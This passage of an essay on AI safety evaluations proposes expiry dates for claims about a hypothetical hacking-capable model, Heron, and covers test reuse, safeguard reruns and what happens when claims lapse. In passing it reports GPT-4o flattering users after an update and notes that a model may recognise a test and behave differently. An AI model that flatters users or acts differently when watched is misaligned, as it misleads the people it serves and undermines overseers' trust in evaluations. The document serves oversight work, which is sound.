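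A better rule is that the upper bound for each new version must stay below the threshold. In another template, Lee and colleagues similarly require the developer to show that any difference from a comparison system is smaller than a preset limit. That rule also works here, provided each new version is compared with the last fully tested one.

### Reuse what an update leaves intact

An update rarely makes the whole evaluation obsolete. Reynolds describes each study by five features: the object tested, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period. After a change, testers need to recheck only the steps of the argument that depended on what changed. They can often reuse task definitions, scoring rules, reference answers and evidence about unchanged parts. Claims about what the model produces need new evidence once the model has changed materially.

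For Heron, this would work roughly as follows:

- After new weights, the developer keeps the 20 networks, the scoring rules and the argument for the threshold, and repeats the 200 attempts. The engineers' notes on elicitation give them a head start, but they can't assume that the new model will respond in the same way.
- After a new filter, the 5% stands, because the testers had turned the old filter off. The developer repeats only the safeguard tests.
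- After the developer adds web access, it repeats the attempts with the new tool and first checks whether solutions to the networks are online.
- After a fall in prices, the measurement stands, but its token cap may no longer match what attackers can afford.

The attempts themselves cost about $2,000. Most of the expense is probably in building the networks and paying the engineers, so reuse can save a good deal, but it depends on knowing what changed. Reynolds concludes that if a provider won't freeze a version or explain its updates, users should approve the system only for narrower uses or under conditions. Frequent updates sometimes make the planned use impractical.

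Reuse can also go wrong when someone combines results from tests run under different conditions. Suppose a bank's security staff catch 95% of human intruders in an exercise, and the bank concludes that Heron would succeed only 0.25% of the time (5% of 5%). Heron's 5% success rate comes from undefended networks, and the 95% comes from human intruders, who may be easier or harder to catch than a fast automated agent. Both figures are correct, but multiplying them doesn't give Heron's success rate against the bank's staff, which nobody has tested.

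Barrett and colleagues had this problem when they tried to reuse a safety case that Google DeepMind had published for its own model. The safety case covered use inside Google and assumed Google's oversight, which a customer doesn't get. Reviewers also took the level of harm in the safety case to mean more than $1 billion, while RobotCorp's limit was $10 million. Barrett and colleagues recommend that AI developers publish the conditions under which each claim holds for customers, as suppliers of safety-critical parts do in the car and railway industries.

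### Lifetimes for different kinds of claim

One end date wouldn't suit every claim, so the table gives a latest review date for each kind, counted from the end of testing. Only two of the figures come from published work, and applying even those more widely is an inference.

| Kind of claim | Latest review | Lapses earlier if | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated ability | None | Never, for the tested version | Inference |
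| Inability, wide margin | 6 months | The weights, tools or threshold change | METR's six-month projection; wider use is inference |
| Inability, near the threshold | 1 month | Someone releases a stronger model or scaffold | Inference |
| Safeguards: refusal of direct requests | 1 week | The filter or the model changes | Inference from SecureBio's reruns |
| Safeguards: resistance to experts | 1 month | The safeguards change or someone publishes a new attack | Inference |
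| Behavioural tendency | 3 months | The weights, system prompt or tools change | Barrett and colleagues' window for RobotCorp; wider use is inference |

A claim that a model can do something needs no expiry date once the model has done it, because later events can't change that result. The reader only has to check whether anyone still uses the version that was tested.

Whether a margin is wide depends on the size of recent jumps. Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon was about 1.2 doublings longer than its predecessor's. A margin of at least 2.4 doublings, enough for two such jumps, is reasonably wide, and a margin of less than 1.2 is near the threshold. Heron's margin of 1.7 doublings, measured from the upper bound, is in between, so three months seems about right for it.

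Safeguard claims get the shortest lifetimes because developers can change a filter at any time and often do. In SecureBio's reruns, one system changed sharply within a week while others held steady for longer, and a reader can't tell in advance how a given system will behave. Refusal rates take little work to measure, so developers can easily check them every week. Expert attacks take much more work, so those results expire after a month, which is a compromise between how quickly attackers learn and how often skilled people can repeat the test.

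The three-month figure for behavioural tendencies is the weakest of the six. It was chosen for an invented company, and real behaviour can change much faster, as when an update made GPT-4o flatter its users within days. A tendency result can also be wrong from the start if the model recognised the test, and setting an end date doesn't prevent that.

Many public claims combine claims of several kinds, and they last only as long as the shortest-lived one they depend on. "Members of the public can't use Heron to break into networks" may rest on both Heron's low ability and a working filter. The claim can last for months if the low ability is enough by itself, but the developer should check it every week if it also needs the filter.

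### Objections to expiry dates

A single expiry date for all claims would be arbitrary, because some verdicts go out of date much faster than others. In *Approved Too Late*, Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026) study automated guardrails in which a language model approves an action, but the situation may change before the system carries it out. When they replayed the same actions eight time steps later in five simulated environments, the verdict changed in 5.3% of cases in the most stable environment and 48.4% in the least stable.

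Shraga and colleagues therefore give each approval its own lifetime, which depends on how large the safety margin was and how much the situation had been changing recently. Their timescale is far shorter than a safety evaluation's, so this is only an analogy, but Heron's date came from the same two quantities, margin and pace. A reader who disagrees with the pace can put in another figure and get another date. Leaving the date out is also a choice, because people then treat the claim as valid indefinitely.

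A more serious worry is that people will trust the claim until the date and ignore everything else, since qualifications tend to get lost. Samadi discusses OpenAI's report on GPT-4o, which rated the model "Medium" for persuasion, even though the text version had only "marginally" crossed the line from low risk and the voice version was still low. Samadi thinks the one-word label is likely to spread further than the details, though the essay doesn't measure what readers remember.

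Developers can reduce this problem by writing a short version that is hard to separate from its conditions, such as "heron-2026-11-02 succeeded on 5% of attempts in November 2026; review by 27 February 2027". They should publish the current status of each claim in one place and update it on the day a trigger fires. Some readers will still rely on the date, and a missed trigger can then mislead them for up to three months, but an undated claim can mislead them for years.

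Expiry dates could also burden small developers. Repeating Heron's 200 attempts four times a year costs about $8,000, but it also takes two engineers 15 working days each time, which is a lot for a company of ten people. Reusing old tests helps, and so does doing less testing when a model is far below the level of concern. A model that fails every easy task on a hacking test probably doesn't need a month of expert elicitation. Small companies that build on someone else's model can rely partly on that developer's evidence, if the developer publishes the conditions and announces changes.

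A small developer with a model near a danger threshold would still have to pay for frequent tests. This seems justified, because a dangerous model from a small company can do as much harm as one from a large one. Governments could pay for some of the testing if they wanted to keep such companies in the market.

Anthropic's experience supports the last objection. It found that its three-month rule led teams to prioritize testing often over testing well. Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that approves whatever the company has already decided. A deadline every few weeks could easily lead to paper safety.

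One remedy is to let light tests shorten a claim's validity but never extend it. If a weekly automated run shows Heron at 12%, the claim lapses at once. If it shows 5%, the expiry date stays where it was, and only a full evaluation with fresh elicitation can move it. This keeps light tests from providing false reassurance. Feakins and colleagues would want more, since they think a system's safety should rest on careful decisions throughout development as well as on tests of the finished product. They compare it to aviation, where engineers don't call an aircraft safe merely because it didn't crash during testing.

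### What should follow when a claim lapses

When an end date passes, the claim is unresolved in Reynolds's terms, rather than defeated, because nobody has learned anything new about the model. But a trigger can show that the claim is false. If a second team gets Heron to succeed on 26% of attempts, for example, the developer shouldn't wait 30 days before acting.

The mildest response is a warning that the claim has lapsed. It takes almost no effort, and it is enough when the margin was wide and the possible harm limited. But the people who most need the warning, such as customers who read the original report a year ago, may never see it. It also gives the developer little reason to hurry with the next test.

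Restricting access works well for claims near a threshold. RobotCorp's rule is a good example because it removes the agent's riskiest permission but keeps the agent useful, since engineers can still read and merge its suggestions themselves. Heron's developer could remove command-line access for customers it hasn't vetted and keep the model available for writing and reviewing code.

The strictest option is to presume that the model is dangerous until someone shows otherwise. This makes sense if the next step is irreversible. For example, a developer that wants to publish Heron's weights based on a lapsed claim should have to renew the claim first. But the presumption would be excessive as a general rule. Anthropic once finished its tests three days late, and presuming every model dangerous over such a delay would cause far more disruption than the risk warranted.

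Harsh consequences can also backfire, because the developer usually writes the claim. If a lapse means losing customers, the developer has a reason to choose a distant expiry date and vague triggers, just as Anthropic's earlier policy gave it a reason not to declare that it had crossed a threshold. An outside reviewer could approve the date and triggers before the result is known, when neither side can tell whom they will favour. Gradual consequences would also weaken the incentive. Heron's developer could post a warning on the day of the lapse, restrict the command line after 30 days, and after 90 days treat the model as if it had passed the 20% threshold and apply all the required protections.
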